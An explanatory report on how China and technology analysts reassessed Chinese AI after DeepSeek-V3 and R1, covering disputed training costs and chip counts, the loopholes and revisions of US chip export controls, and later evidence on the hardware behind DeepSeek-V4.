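# How China analysts reassessed Chinese AI after DeepSeek-V3 and R1

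## What did DeepSeek release, and what had analysts of Chinese AI said before?

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that builds large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In December 2024 it released a general-purpose model, DeepSeek-V3, and on January 20, 2025 a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1. Both came close to the best models US companies then offered the public, and DeepSeek reported a strikingly low training cost for V3. By then the United States had spent more than two years trying to keep the most advanced AI chips out of China. So Western analysts of Chinese AI began to argue about what the models had really cost, whether the chip controls were failing, and how far behind China was.

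Four people took part in that argument throughout. Gregory Allen directed the AI centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and wrote influential analyses of the controls. Lennart Heim worked on computing power and AI policy at RAND, another think tank. Jordan Schneider hosted ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter. Paul Triolo advised on China and technology at the consultancy DGA Group. Each had published on chips, computing power or Chinese AI before R1, so their expectations can be compared with what happened.

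### V3, R1 and the market's reaction

V3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token (a word or piece of a word), because a routing mechanism sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks. Engineers call this design a mixture of experts. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) stated that it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, and that the main stage of training took less than two months. It put the cost of the training run at about $5.6 million, a figure that later caused most of the controversy.

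In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5 on MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions, and 59.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The company described it as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. V3 trailed both models on English factual recall and was slightly behind Claude on software engineering. It did best in mathematics and competitive programming.

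R1, a reasoning model, followed within weeks. Reasoning models write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which helps most with mathematics and code. OpenAI had introduced the approach to the public a few months earlier with its o1 model. DeepSeek used an early R1-series model to train V3 in some of its reasoning, then built the released version of R1 on top of V3.

DeepSeek published R1 on the day of President Trump's second inauguration, and the wider public took about a week to notice. By January 27, DeepSeek's iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies train on, lost more than $600 billion of market value in one day, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Nvidia's shares later recovered most of the loss,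 and ChatGPT regained its place in the store.

### The hedge fund behind DeepSeek

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder and chief executive, came to AI from finance. In 2015 he co-founded High-Flyer, DeepSeek's parent company, a hedge fund that trades by algorithm and used deep learning to choose its trades. High-Flyer also did some high-frequency trading, in which firms compete over billionths of a second and spend heavily on faster computers and networks. CSIS traced much of DeepSeek's skill at efficient training to this background, and people at leading US laboratories told CSIS that they recruit from the same industry.

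High-Flyer supplied the hardware too. Liang said it started with one AI chip and had 100 in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. By mid-2022, the Financial Times reported, the fund had more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100, then the world's most advanced AI chip, and had spent 1.2 billion yuan (roughly $180 million) on two data centres. Only four other companies in China owned as many A100s, all of them large technology firms. High-Flyer made these purchases before the first US chip controls. When Liang set up DeepSeek in 2023, with the stated aim of reaching artificial general intelligence, the company therefore already had computing power and a research budget that an ordinary start-up would have had to seek from others.

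DeepSeek also had a track record before V3. DeepSeek-V2, released in May 2024, already used two of the techniques that made V3 cheap: the company's version of the mixture of experts, and a method of compressing the model's working memory of earlier text. Anyone following the company's technical papers could have seen the direction of its work seven months before V3, even if they couldn't have predicted the result.

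### How the chip rules let the H800 through

On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration announced export controls that restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. The controls applied to the whole country, whereas earlier rules had mostly targeted military users or named companies. The chip rules set thresholds for processing power (the amount of arithmetic a chip can do) and interconnect speed (roughly how fast it can exchange data with other chips). Both matter because training a large model takes thousands of chips working together.

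The ban applied only to chips that exceeded both thresholds, and this was its weakness. US officials knew the rule would stop sales of the A100 and its successor, the H100, and expected Chinese customers to fall back on the 2017 V100. They wrongly assumed that Nvidia would need years to design a new chip that stayed under one threshold. Chipmakers build spare circuits and electrical fuses into their products so that they can switch off a defective part without discarding the whole chip. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia blew fuses on finished A100s to slow their interconnect, left the processing power unchanged, and sold the result in China as the A800. The H800, a version of the H100, needed some re-engineering but used the same idea.

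Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not fix it until October 2023. In the intervening year Nvidia's disclosed sales to China passed $9 billion, though that sum includes chips with little use in AI. Under the updated rule, processing power alone was enough to ban a chip. The update also replaced the interconnect test with a measure of processing power per square millimetre of silicon, so that buyers could not get round the rule by wiring together many small chips. The Commerce Department could review individual sales of some chips that fell below the threshold for a ban, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit this category.

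DeepSeek said it trained V3 on H800s, which any Chinese company could buy legally until October 2023. It describes a scheduling method that overlaps most of the communication between chips with computation, and custom code for moving data across the cluster. This engineering suits the H800, which could calculate as fast as the chips available elsewhere but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

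Washington later turned to two other bottlenecks. The first was high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside an AI chip's processor to feed it data quickly. A package of US controls restricted its sale to China on December 2, 2024. *U.S. Allies' Export Controls* (Allen and Goldston, 2025) counts this package as the first of four far-reaching updates in the administration's last months. The second bottleneck was foundries, which manufacture chips to other companies' designs. In October 2024 a teardown by the research firm TechInsights suggested that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made processors for Huawei's Ascend 910B, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips, perhaps through an intermediary. TSMC soon told Chinese clients that it would stop making AI chips for them at 7 nanometres and below. In January 2025 a new US rule required foundries to presume that an advanced chip was a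 restricted AI chip unless there was good evidence otherwise. These measures could not have affected V3 because DeepSeek already had the chips for it.

### Allen and Triolo on the controls

Allen and Triolo disagreed about US export controls well before anyone argued over R1, and they drew on partly different sources. Triolo is a consultant. The biographical note to his 2024 paper with Kendra Schaefer lists his post at Albright Stonebridge, part of DGA Group, but not the firm's clients. In CSIS's *China's Semiconductor Industry Advances despite U.S. Export Controls*, he described his main article of that year as written "from the viewpoint of the global industry". He often cites US toolmakers, which lose sales because of the controls. Allen drew heavily on interviews with government officials as well as industry executives. In *China's Pursuit of Defense Technologies*, he told a congressional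 commission in 2023 that CSIS takes no institutional policy positions. The think tank published both men, and Triolo held a non-resident post there. These differences are useful context for their arguments but don't settle who was right.

Allen published *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* in October 2022. As CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* summarises him, the administration wanted to cut China off from high-end chips, from the tools to design and make its own, and from the components to build those tools. In 2023, he wrote in CSIS's *China's New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* that the rules had set leading Chinese chip firms back by years. He expected the damage to compound because the administration meant to keep the controls' thresholds fixed, whereas earlier controls had raised them every few years as technology improved.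 He expected China to stay near a fixed level while the rest of the world advanced.

That forecast was about hardware, and Allen had reservations. Late in 2023 he told The Wire China that the aim had never been "crushing China immediately in AI"; the original limits froze chip sales at about the state of the art of early 2020. He said the chips Nvidia had been selling under the first rules did not seem to put Chinese developers at much of a disadvantage. He also said Huawei's new phone, with a 7-nanometre chip from the Chinese foundry SMIC, had challenged the official assumption that a lack of spare parts would cripple SMIC's production. He thought the worst policy available was to frighten China into self-reliance while still selling it what it needed to get there. He expected the October 2023 update to do a lot to close the gap in the chip rules, and he wanted more allied countries to join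 in.

Triolo thought the approach itself would fail. In *A New Era for the Chinese Semiconductor Industry*, which American Affairs published in early 2024, he predicted that the US belief in denying technology would "founder on the rocks of reality". He argued that chipmaking is applied science, with many difficult routes to a given level of performance, and that Chinese firms would find routes that worked well enough. The controls had also given those firms a new motive to do so, since most would have preferred to keep buying the best foreign tools. He expected Huawei to lead the effort and SMIC to meet a growing share of China's demand for AI chips with the foreign lithography machines it already owned.

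He was much more cautious about the near term, and about AI in particular. Triolo and Schaefer (2024), in *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024*, judged that stockpiled Nvidia chips and some domestic ones would let Chinese developers train most models for another twelve to eighteen months. They expected training to become harder after that. US companies were assembling clusters of tens or even hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, which Triolo and Schaefer considered largely out of reach for Chinese firms. They thought Chinese developers could probably stay competitive only by building on open-source tools, such as Meta's Llama models. The seven start-ups they placed at the centre of the Chinese field did not include DeepSeek. Within a year, developers abroad were themselves building on a Chinese open-weight model.

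In November 2024 Triolo wrote in American Affairs that China's chip industry seemed unlikely to "catch up" under such heavy controls, but that it might "once again astonish the world" in 2025. He had been looking at Huawei and SMIC, but the surprise came from DeepSeek, whose V3 ran on Nvidia chips. In the same article he also wrote that Chinese companies had engineers quite capable of designing advanced training systems out of whatever hardware and software they could get, a description that fits DeepSeek well.

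Allen and Triolo both knew that Chinese companies had bought very large numbers of good Nvidia chips before October 2023, which much of the commentary of January 2025 missed. Allen cited a statement by Tencent, the Chinese technology company, that it had enough A800s and H800s for several years. A strong Chinese model at the end of 2024 was compatible with both men's views of the controls, which differed on what would happen once the stockpiles aged.

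### Heim's two effects

Heim's contribution was more abstract. In November 2023, while at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, he co-wrote *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), which examined what happens to leaders and followers as training gets cheaper. Costs fall quickly. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

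Their model has two steps. Hardware converts an investment *i*, in dollars, into a number of computing operations, *H*(*i*). Algorithms convert those operations into performance, so *p* = *A*(*H*(*i*)). Both conversions improve over time, as chips deliver more operations per dollar and better algorithms get more performance out of each operation. The investment needed for a fixed performance *p* therefore falls, and more companies can afford to reach it, which is the access effect. The performance effect is that a fixed investment *i* yields higher performance, including for the biggest spender.

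If training becomes ten times more efficient, both leaders and followers can train better models. A company with $10 million can train a model that used to cost $100 million, and a company with $100 million can train one that would have cost $1 billion. The smaller company can then match what the larger one could train before, but it is still behind.

The simple version assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets the same improvements, and that nobody can use a model trained by someone else. Pilz and colleagues then relaxed each assumption. In practice, the leaders were raising their spending faster than others and publishing less about their methods, which widens the gap. Followers can catch up on tasks where performance beyond some level brings little practical benefit. Leaders can also lose their advantage by releasing a model's parameters or through theft.

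The framework implies that someone would match the US models of mid-2024 for much less money, as DeepSeek did. DeepSeek fits less well with how Pilz and colleagues expected algorithmic advances to happen. They expected these advances to concentrate in the companies with the most computing power and to spread through leaks or parallel invention, but DeepSeek made important advances with far less computing power and published them. The framework's curves are also conceptual and give no rates. A follower could be six months or three years behind and either lag would be consistent with it, so it is better read as a way of interpreting DeepSeek than as a prediction of it.

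### Schneider and the interview with Liang

Schneider, who had worked for the Chinese video app Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the consultancy Eurasia Group, had the best claim to have noticed DeepSeek itself. In 2024, before R1 was released, ChinaTalk published an English version of an interview in which Liang, DeepSeek's chief executive, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) and many others later quoted that line.

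In undated notes to a ChinaTalk episode with Heim and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, Schneider joked that Chinese laboratories' algorithmic progress had surprised everyone except regular listeners. That is a fair claim about ChinaTalk's coverage, but neither the joke nor publishing the interview with Liang amounts to a prediction of how good DeepSeek's next model would be.

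## How much did the models cost, and how many chips did DeepSeek have?

The most widely repeated figure in January 2025 was $5.576 million, DeepSeek's stated cost for training V3. The company calculated this by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one chip running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Its technical report divides the hours into three stages.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
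|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training is the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The first row multiplies DeepSeek's reported rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens by 14.8 trillion tokens. Context extension teaches the model to handle longer documents, and post-training turns it into a usable assistant. Divided across 2,048 chips, the total is 1,361 hours per chip, or about 57 days.

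The GPU-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, multiplied the computation V3 needs per token by the number of training tokens and compared the result with the cluster's capacity. On those numbers, the cluster would have needed about two weeks at full theoretical speed. DeepSeek reported about eight weeks, so its chips would have averaged roughly a quarter of their peak speed, which is normal for a large training run. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used general formulas for how training compute grows with model size and data, and predicted about 2.5 million GPU-hours. Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's US competitor Anthropic, also took DeepSeek's figure at face value. But he pointed out in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that outsiders can verify the model's size and not the number of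 tokens, and the calculation depends on both.

V3's dollar cost is a less reliable measure than its GPU-hours. The dollar figure assumes a rent of $2 per GPU-hour, which DeepSeek didn't pay because it trained V3 on its own cluster. The Next Platform said in *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* that it had no idea whether $2 was the going rate in China, and the scaling-law estimate used a price closer to $1.20. Measured in GPU-hours, V3 took little compute to train. Meta used eleven times as many, 30.84 million hours on the faster H100, to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model that *Rethinking LLM Advancement* rates as comparable to V3 or worse. Most of the difference probably comes from V3's mixture of experts, since Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token and V3 uses 37 billion.

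### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek stated in the same report that its total excludes earlier research and trial runs. Heim and Huang, writing on ChinaTalk the week after R1 came out, added that it also leaves out staff time, data and infrastructure setup. These omitted costs are large. For example, a whole team spent several months developing DeepSeek's method for compressing the model's working memory, according to *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis by Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

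Much of the commentary nevertheless compared the $5.576 million with the billions that US companies spend in total. A fairer comparison is with another training run. Amodei said Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, without giving an exact number. That is somewhere between four and ten times as much as V3, but DeepSeek trained V3 later, when costs had fallen for everyone.

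Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought it deceptive to price a model by its final training run alone. In *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, published in Interconnects, he warned readers to remember how much the impression such numbers give matters to DeepSeek. Allen agreed about the method but defended the company, writing in his March 2025 report for CSIS that DeepSeek had been very clear about what it had and had not counted.

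Allen got one of the exclusions wrong. He wrote that the figure covers only the final pre-training run and leaves out the computing cost of post-training, but DeepSeek's table includes 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, for post-training. Allen repeated the mistake in *DeepSeek*, his later testimony to a House subcommittee. Heim and Huang also described the figure as pre-training only, as did the SemiAnalysis team. Post-training accounts for less than 0.2% of the total, so the error doesn't affect Allen's larger point. The figure does leave out the work that turned V3 into R1, a separate and larger job whose cost DeepSeek had not yet published.

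### The 50,000 chips

The other famous number came from Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who believed that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips. They put total server spending at about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate the servers. CSIS gives a fuller breakdown: at least 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, plus 10,000 older A100s, for $1.63 billion.

The estimate rests on anonymous industry sources, and Patel and colleagues were "confident" only that hardware spending had passed $500 million. They also wrote that DeepSeek had many more H20s on order, so some of the 30,000 may not have arrived by January 2025.

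None of this contradicts the $5.576 million, which is the cost of using 2,048 chips for eight weeks. The larger figure is the purchase cost of everything the group was thought to own. Running 50,000 chips for a year would supply 438 million GPU-hours, and V3's final run used about 0.6% of that number. High-Flyer and DeepSeek shared the chips, kept them in more than one place, and used them for trading, research and serving customers as well as for training. Even the V3 cluster cost far more to buy than to use for the run. The $1.63 billion averages about $27,000 for each of the 60,000 chips on the SemiAnalysis list, so 2,048 chips would cost around $55 million at that price. H800s probably cost more than the average and H20s less, but even a rough estimate shows that a rival starting from nothing with $6 million could not have repeated the run.

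DeepSeek's large stock of chips may also help explain why its final training run cost so little. Heim and Huang argued that a company may need many chips to learn how to use few, because efficient methods come from trial and error. On that view, the final run was cheap because of experiments that DeepSeek left out of its cost figure.

As the figure of 50,000 chips spread, people applied it to different chips. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. Thompson guessed that Wang got the number from a November 2024 post by Dylan Patel, which referred to Hopper chips in general. Amodei also said "50,000 H100's" in interviews, but corrected himself in a footnote to his essay. Heim and Huang wrote that DeepSeek "reportedly maintains a 50,000 H800 cluster".

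DeepSeek could have bought a fleet of H800s legally, but not a fleet of H100s. The SemiAnalysis mix includes 10,000 chips that DeepSeek should not have been able to buy, but most of it is H20s, which are much weaker for training. Heim and Huang's version therefore overstated DeepSeek's training power and removed the suspicion of smuggling. However, they did write "reportedly", and SemiAnalysis didn't publish its breakdown until the end of that week.

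### Did DeepSeek tell the truth about its chips?

DeepSeek's claim that it trained on 2,048 H800s is weak evidence, because the company would have had a motive to lie if it had used H100s. As Allen noted, disclosing them would have meant admitting to the use of banned hardware. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), the company's follow-up paper on hardware, repeats the claim but doesn't make it more credible.

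Thompson found better evidence in the model's design. Each H800 has 132 processing units, and DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of them, about 15%, to manage communication with other chips. Nvidia's usual programming tools do not allow this, so the engineers wrote in a lower-level language close to the chip's own instructions. All this took a great deal of labour, and its purpose was to compensate for a slow interconnect. Thompson argued in Stratechery that this only makes sense if DeepSeek had H800s. A company with H100s would probably have built a bigger cluster and skipped most of the work.

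Allen wrote for CSIS that the argument strongly suggests DeepSeek owned many H800s and that such chips are enough to train a model as good as V3, but does not show that DeepSeek had no other kinds of chips. A company can write careful code for one cluster while running another on H100s, and Allen cited Chinese press reports that DeepSeek had used H100s for R1.

The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* concluded in April 2025 that it would be very hard for an outsider to verify DeepSeek's account of its chips by examining the model. The report found no technical evidence that the company evaded the export controls, and calculated that its methods would produce the claimed efficiency on 2,048 H800s. The team could not confirm that DeepSeek used those chips. Investigators could buy the same hardware, rebuild DeepSeek's code and see whether the speed matches, but this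 would be expensive, and a match would show only that the account is possible. The team thought indirect clues such as power consumption, materials and staffing would be more useful.

The claim about V3 is therefore probably true, mainly because of the engineering. Neither Thompson's argument nor the Virginia calculation bears on whether DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s. Amodei thought that any H100s DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Industry sources told CSIS that large-scale smuggling of H100s into China was under way by early 2024, months before DeepSeek trained V3, but this does not show that DeepSeek bought any.

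DeepSeek may also have rented chips. Heim and Huang pointed out that the export controls did not cover access to chips through cloud providers, Chinese or foreign, so DeepSeek could use as much cloud computing as it liked. Patel and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek had "access to" its H100s, which could include rented ones, although they also said that the company mostly ran its own data centres. When DeepSeek reopened registration after the rush of new users in early 2025, Allen took this as a sign that the company had bought or rented more capacity.

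### Why analysts called the saving a continuation of a trend

Allen, Heim and Amodei all accepted that V3 was cheap to train but denied that this was a break with the past. Allen's argument used two rates from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI. Algorithms were improving about threefold a year, so a given level of performance needed a third as much computing after twelve months. The computing power available was growing 4.6-fold a year. Multiplied together, the rates give a leading laboratory 13.8 times as much effective computing each year.

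The first rate drives the access and performance effects that Heim described in 2023. Heim and Huang applied both effects to V3 and called its lower computing requirement "not surprising". Leading developers' costs still rose because they put the savings into larger models.

Amodei guessed that the cost of a given capability fell about fourfold a year, so a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet should have cost a quarter to a third as much by the time DeepSeek trained V3. He judged V3 to be weaker than the best US models by about a factor of two in training cost, which he considered generous to DeepSeek. Together, these estimates meant that a saving of about eightfold would be normal. Since Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, V3's $5.6 million was "on-trend at best". Epoch's slower rate gives an expected saving of about sixfold and much the same conclusion.

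Amodei's choice of comparison weakens his argument. He measured V3 against his own company's model, using a cost he declined to state exactly and a quality gap he estimated himself, in an essay written to defend export controls. Against Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released only five months before V3, the trend predicts less than a twofold saving, but DeepSeek achieved an elevenfold one. Llama was an unusually expensive way to reach that level, so this comparison makes DeepSeek look better. Still, V3 was ahead of any other model that a company had published in full. Patel and colleagues reasonably called falling costs routine and expected another fivefold drop by the end of 2025, while crediting DeepSeek with reaching this combination of price and capability first.

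Allen and Amodei were, however, surprised that the laboratory was Chinese. Allen added that DeepSeek's technical staff seemed to have been trained almost entirely in China.

### What DeepSeek disclosed about R1

The January 2025 paper on R1 gave no training cost. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek had left it out deliberately. They believed that R1 had needed a lot of computing power, especially to generate training data, and that publishing the cost would have revealed that DeepSeek had more chips than it wanted to admit. Amodei, by contrast, guessed that producing R1 "was probably very cheap" once DeepSeek had V3.

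DeepSeek published R1's training cost in September 2025, in the supplement to its *Nature* article *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. It first trained R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely by trial and error, for about 198 hours on 512 H800s. Training R1 took roughly 80 hours on the same number of chips, and creating example data took 5,000 GPU-hours. The total is 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same assumed $2 per GPU-hour.

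Amodei's guess has held up much better. Training R1 on top of V3 took about 5% of the GPU-hours that V3 did, on a quarter as many chips, and the data generation that SemiAnalysis expected to be demanding cost $10,000. But some headlines gave $294,000 as the cost of R1, repeating January's confusion on a smaller scale. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* correctly added the roughly $6 million for the underlying model. The $294,000 also leaves out preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek said it ran on A100s with a much smaller, 30-billion-parameter model. SemiAnalysis could still be right that the research behind R1 consumed far more than the final run.

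The article contradicts the Chinese reports that DeepSeek trained R1 on H100s. But it is still DeepSeek's own account, and a journal's reviewers can no more inspect a data centre in China than the Virginia team could. Nvidia gave the account some support. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* reports that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s before the restrictions took effect, and that US officials had earlier suspected DeepSeek of holding unauthorised H100s. Nvidia has a commercial interest in the answer, but it also has the sales records. Its statement covers the H800s that DeepSeek declared, and cannot rule out that DeepSeek got H100s from someone else.

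## Did DeepSeek show that US export controls were failing?

Within days of R1's release, people were debating what V3's low computing cost meant for US export controls. Some critics said the controls had backfired, because Chinese engineers short of chips had learned to use them more efficiently. Most defenders answered that DeepSeek had trained on chips it bought before the controls were effective. Others thought one model could not show whether the policy was failing, since the controls targeted China's whole AI industry.

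### Scarcity, delay and scale

John Villasenor, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that the controls had backfired. He wrote that companies that can always buy more chips feel little pressure to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers knew they couldn't reach the top by adding more hardware. He expected China eventually to make leading chips of its own and have both the hardware and the efficient methods. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by CSIS, likewise called China's efficiency "a direct response" to the restrictions.

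Triolo was more concerned with the harm the controls did. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review in mid-2025, he put the cost of disruption to chipmakers and their suppliers at hundreds of billions of dollars, without a breakdown. Among the harms, he also counted China's retaliatory bans on critical minerals and the loss of any prospect of a global agreement on AI safety. He feared, too, that a belief that US companies were close to artificial general intelligence could lead Beijing to act against Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips.

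Heim and his co-authors thought the critics were judging the policy too early. Heim and Huang wrote that effective restrictions began only in October 2023 and that Chinese companies were still running data centres they had filled before then. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Ashley Lin and Heim argued that if the Commerce Department had acted sooner, DeepSeek would have had to train V3 on the H20. The H100 has 6.7 times the H20's computing performance. On that ratio, matching V3's 2,048 H800s would take roughly 13,700 H20s. If SemiAnalysis's estimate of its stock is right, DeepSeek may well have owned that many by early 2025, so acting sooner would have made V3 much more expensive but not impossible.

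Triolo objected that supporters could defend the controls indefinitely by saying they needed more time. He noted that some now admitted the controls might take a decade to give the US a clear advantage, and said China's chip industry would have advanced enormously by then. Heim and Huang were more specific about timing, saying the real test would come when Chinese data centres needed upgrading or expansion.

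Dean Ball, then at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, argued instead in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn't* (2025) that the controls were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a given benchmark score. Reasoning models depend on algorithms that good researchers can rediscover, and a company can train cheaply on a stronger model's outputs. But the controls could deny China the computing power to serve such models to millions of people. Some support for this came from DeepSeek's app, which suffered outages and stopped accepting registrations when new users rushed to it in early 2025. DeepSeek blamed cyberattacks, but Allen thought a shortage of chips was far more likely.

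Ball's argument makes it hard to prove from any one model release that the controls are failing. But it also turns the dispute into one about how many chips Chinese companies can get and what they can run on them.

### Where Schneider stood

Schneider recorded an interview with Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, in the week R1 came out. In *DeepSeek and the Future of AI Competition with Miles Brundage*, Schneider (2025) remarked that if the controls were useless, "no one would want to buy the chips anyway". Demand for the chips shows that they were valuable to China, but not that the policy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Schneider also called the Biden administration "somewhat disingenuous" for justifying the controls purely on military grounds. He thought economic growth mattered too, as it had in the Cold War.

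A few days later, in ChinaTalk's interview with the investor Kevin Xu, Schneider said that if there was a real chance that AI would soon bring dramatic military advantages, "you have to take all this export control stuff really seriously". He regretted the harm to the rest of the world from restricting who could work on the technology, but he supported the controls after R1. He also thought China had more spare computing power than people assumed, and that DeepSeek could use it by partnering with a large Chinese technology company.

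### Allen's replies to the backfire argument

Allen agreed that DeepSeek had worked on efficiency, especially on techniques suited to the H800, because that was the most attractive research open to it. But he rejected the conclusion that the controls had helped China, for three reasons.

He first argued that every leading laboratory pursues efficiency anyway. High-Flyer had been obsessed with it before the controls existed, and US companies had strong financial reasons to want it. The available evidence partly supports this, since V3's saving was close to the long-running trend on some comparisons and well ahead of it on others. But the trend does not explain the elaborate code DeepSeek wrote to get round the H800's slow connections. Brundage, who defended the controls, conceded that they had made DeepSeek's efficiency more likely. Analysts still disagree about whether such gains outweighed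 the loss of experiments DeepSeek could not run for lack of chips, and US laboratories publish too little about their own methods for anyone to measure this.

Allen also wrote that it was "entirely possible" China would already lead if the controls had never been imposed. Before the controls, leading Chinese companies spent nearly as much on data centres as their US rivals and published nearly as many highly cited papers. His guess is reasonable, but it is counterfactual, so no evidence could confirm it.

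Allen's last reply was that Nvidia could sell every chip TSMC made for it, so a chip denied to China went to another customer, usually an American one. Oracle's co-founder Larry Ellison said he and Elon Musk had begged Nvidia's chief executive over dinner for more chips. The supply argument is the easiest of Allen's three replies to check, because order backlogs and sales by country are recorded. But Nvidia reportedly shipped a million H20s to China in 2024, during the shortage, so the controls changed which chips China bought and did not simply redirect its share of production to US buyers.

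### What Liang's "four times" measured

Allen supported his case with a number from Liang. Heim and Huang used the same number but described it differently. Allen wrote that US restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times the computing power for the same results, because they had to train on H800s instead of H100s. Heim and Huang called it a "4x compute disadvantage" and treated it as part of the gap in computing power between the two countries.

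ChinaTalk's translation of the July 2024 interview supports neither description. The interviewer had asked Liang why the design of Meta's Llama models was two generations behind the best in the world. Liang answered that China's best work might need twice the computing power for the same result because its model structure and training dynamics lagged. It might also learn only half as much from the same data, which would raise the total to four times the computing power. He was describing the efficiency of Chinese methods, and did not mention the H800 or how many chips anyone owned.

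Heim and Huang quoted most of this passage accurately but mislabeled it. Judging by this interview, Allen's mistake is harder to excuse. He repeated his version to the Senate in December 2025 and cited a page on 36Kr, the Chinese site whose sub-brand published the original. Liang may have said something else about the H800 on another occasion, but what Allen reported is not in the translated passage.

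Read correctly, the number fits poorly with the argument that the controls backfired. Nearly two years into the controls, Liang still thought the best Chinese methods were less efficient than the best foreign ones. V3 closed much of that gap five months later, so scarcity may have helped, but it did not do so quickly.

Liang's well-known complaint about the chip bans came later in the interview, in answer to a question about raising money. According to leaked minutes of a May 2026 investor meeting, reported in Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, he still named computing resources as China's main weakness. Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026) read the transcript the same way. Liang had a reason to stress computing resources to investors, since their money might buy more of them, but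 he had made the same complaint when he said he was not looking for funds.

### How the rules changed after April 2025

The export controls changed repeatedly after R1's release. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, as Heim and his co-authors had urged. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow Nvidia to sell the H200, an improved version of the H100, to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25% share. The Commerce Department began to consider such sales case by case in January 2026. Nvidia still needed a licence to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China.

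In May 2025 the Trump administration withdrew a Biden-era framework that would have limited where companies could install advanced chips around the world, and Chinese companies could keep renting computing power abroad. Since November 19, 2026, a rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply Chinese companies with significant computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule came too late to affect any model discussed here.

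These changes make it harder to judge whether the export controls work. If Chinese laboratories did well in 2026, that could be because the controls were ineffective or because Washington had relaxed them.

### Did the controls bite when data centres needed replacing?

DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026 in two versions, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. The best evidence about which chips were used to train it comes from the models themselves. Training adjusts a neural network from random starting values, and the way a chip generates those values depends partly on how many processor cores it has. Will DePue recovered traces of the starting values from published models and searched for the hardware that would reproduce them. In Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, he reported that both versions of V4 matched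 Blackwell chips, whereas V3 had matched the older Hopper generation.

The match itself is solid. For 24 models whose developers had named their hardware, the method's results matched what the developers had said every time. The method searched about six trillion combinations, so the best match produced by chance would reach about 8 sigma (a measure of how far a result stands above random variation). For each Chinese model that matched Blackwell, the strongest evidence was at least 49 sigma. But the method identifies the chip that created the starting values, and DePue said this supports but does not prove the idea that the same chips did the training. It also doesn't show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law, since DeepSeek might have smuggled them or rented them abroad.

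Assuming DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on Blackwell chips, Unemployment Labs estimated that it used 2,000 to 2,500 of them for two to three months, with a plausible range of 750 to 6,000 chips. The same method gives about the right number of chips for V3. So DeepSeek appears to have trained its 2026 flagship on roughly as many chips as its 2024 one, but the chips were from a much newer generation.

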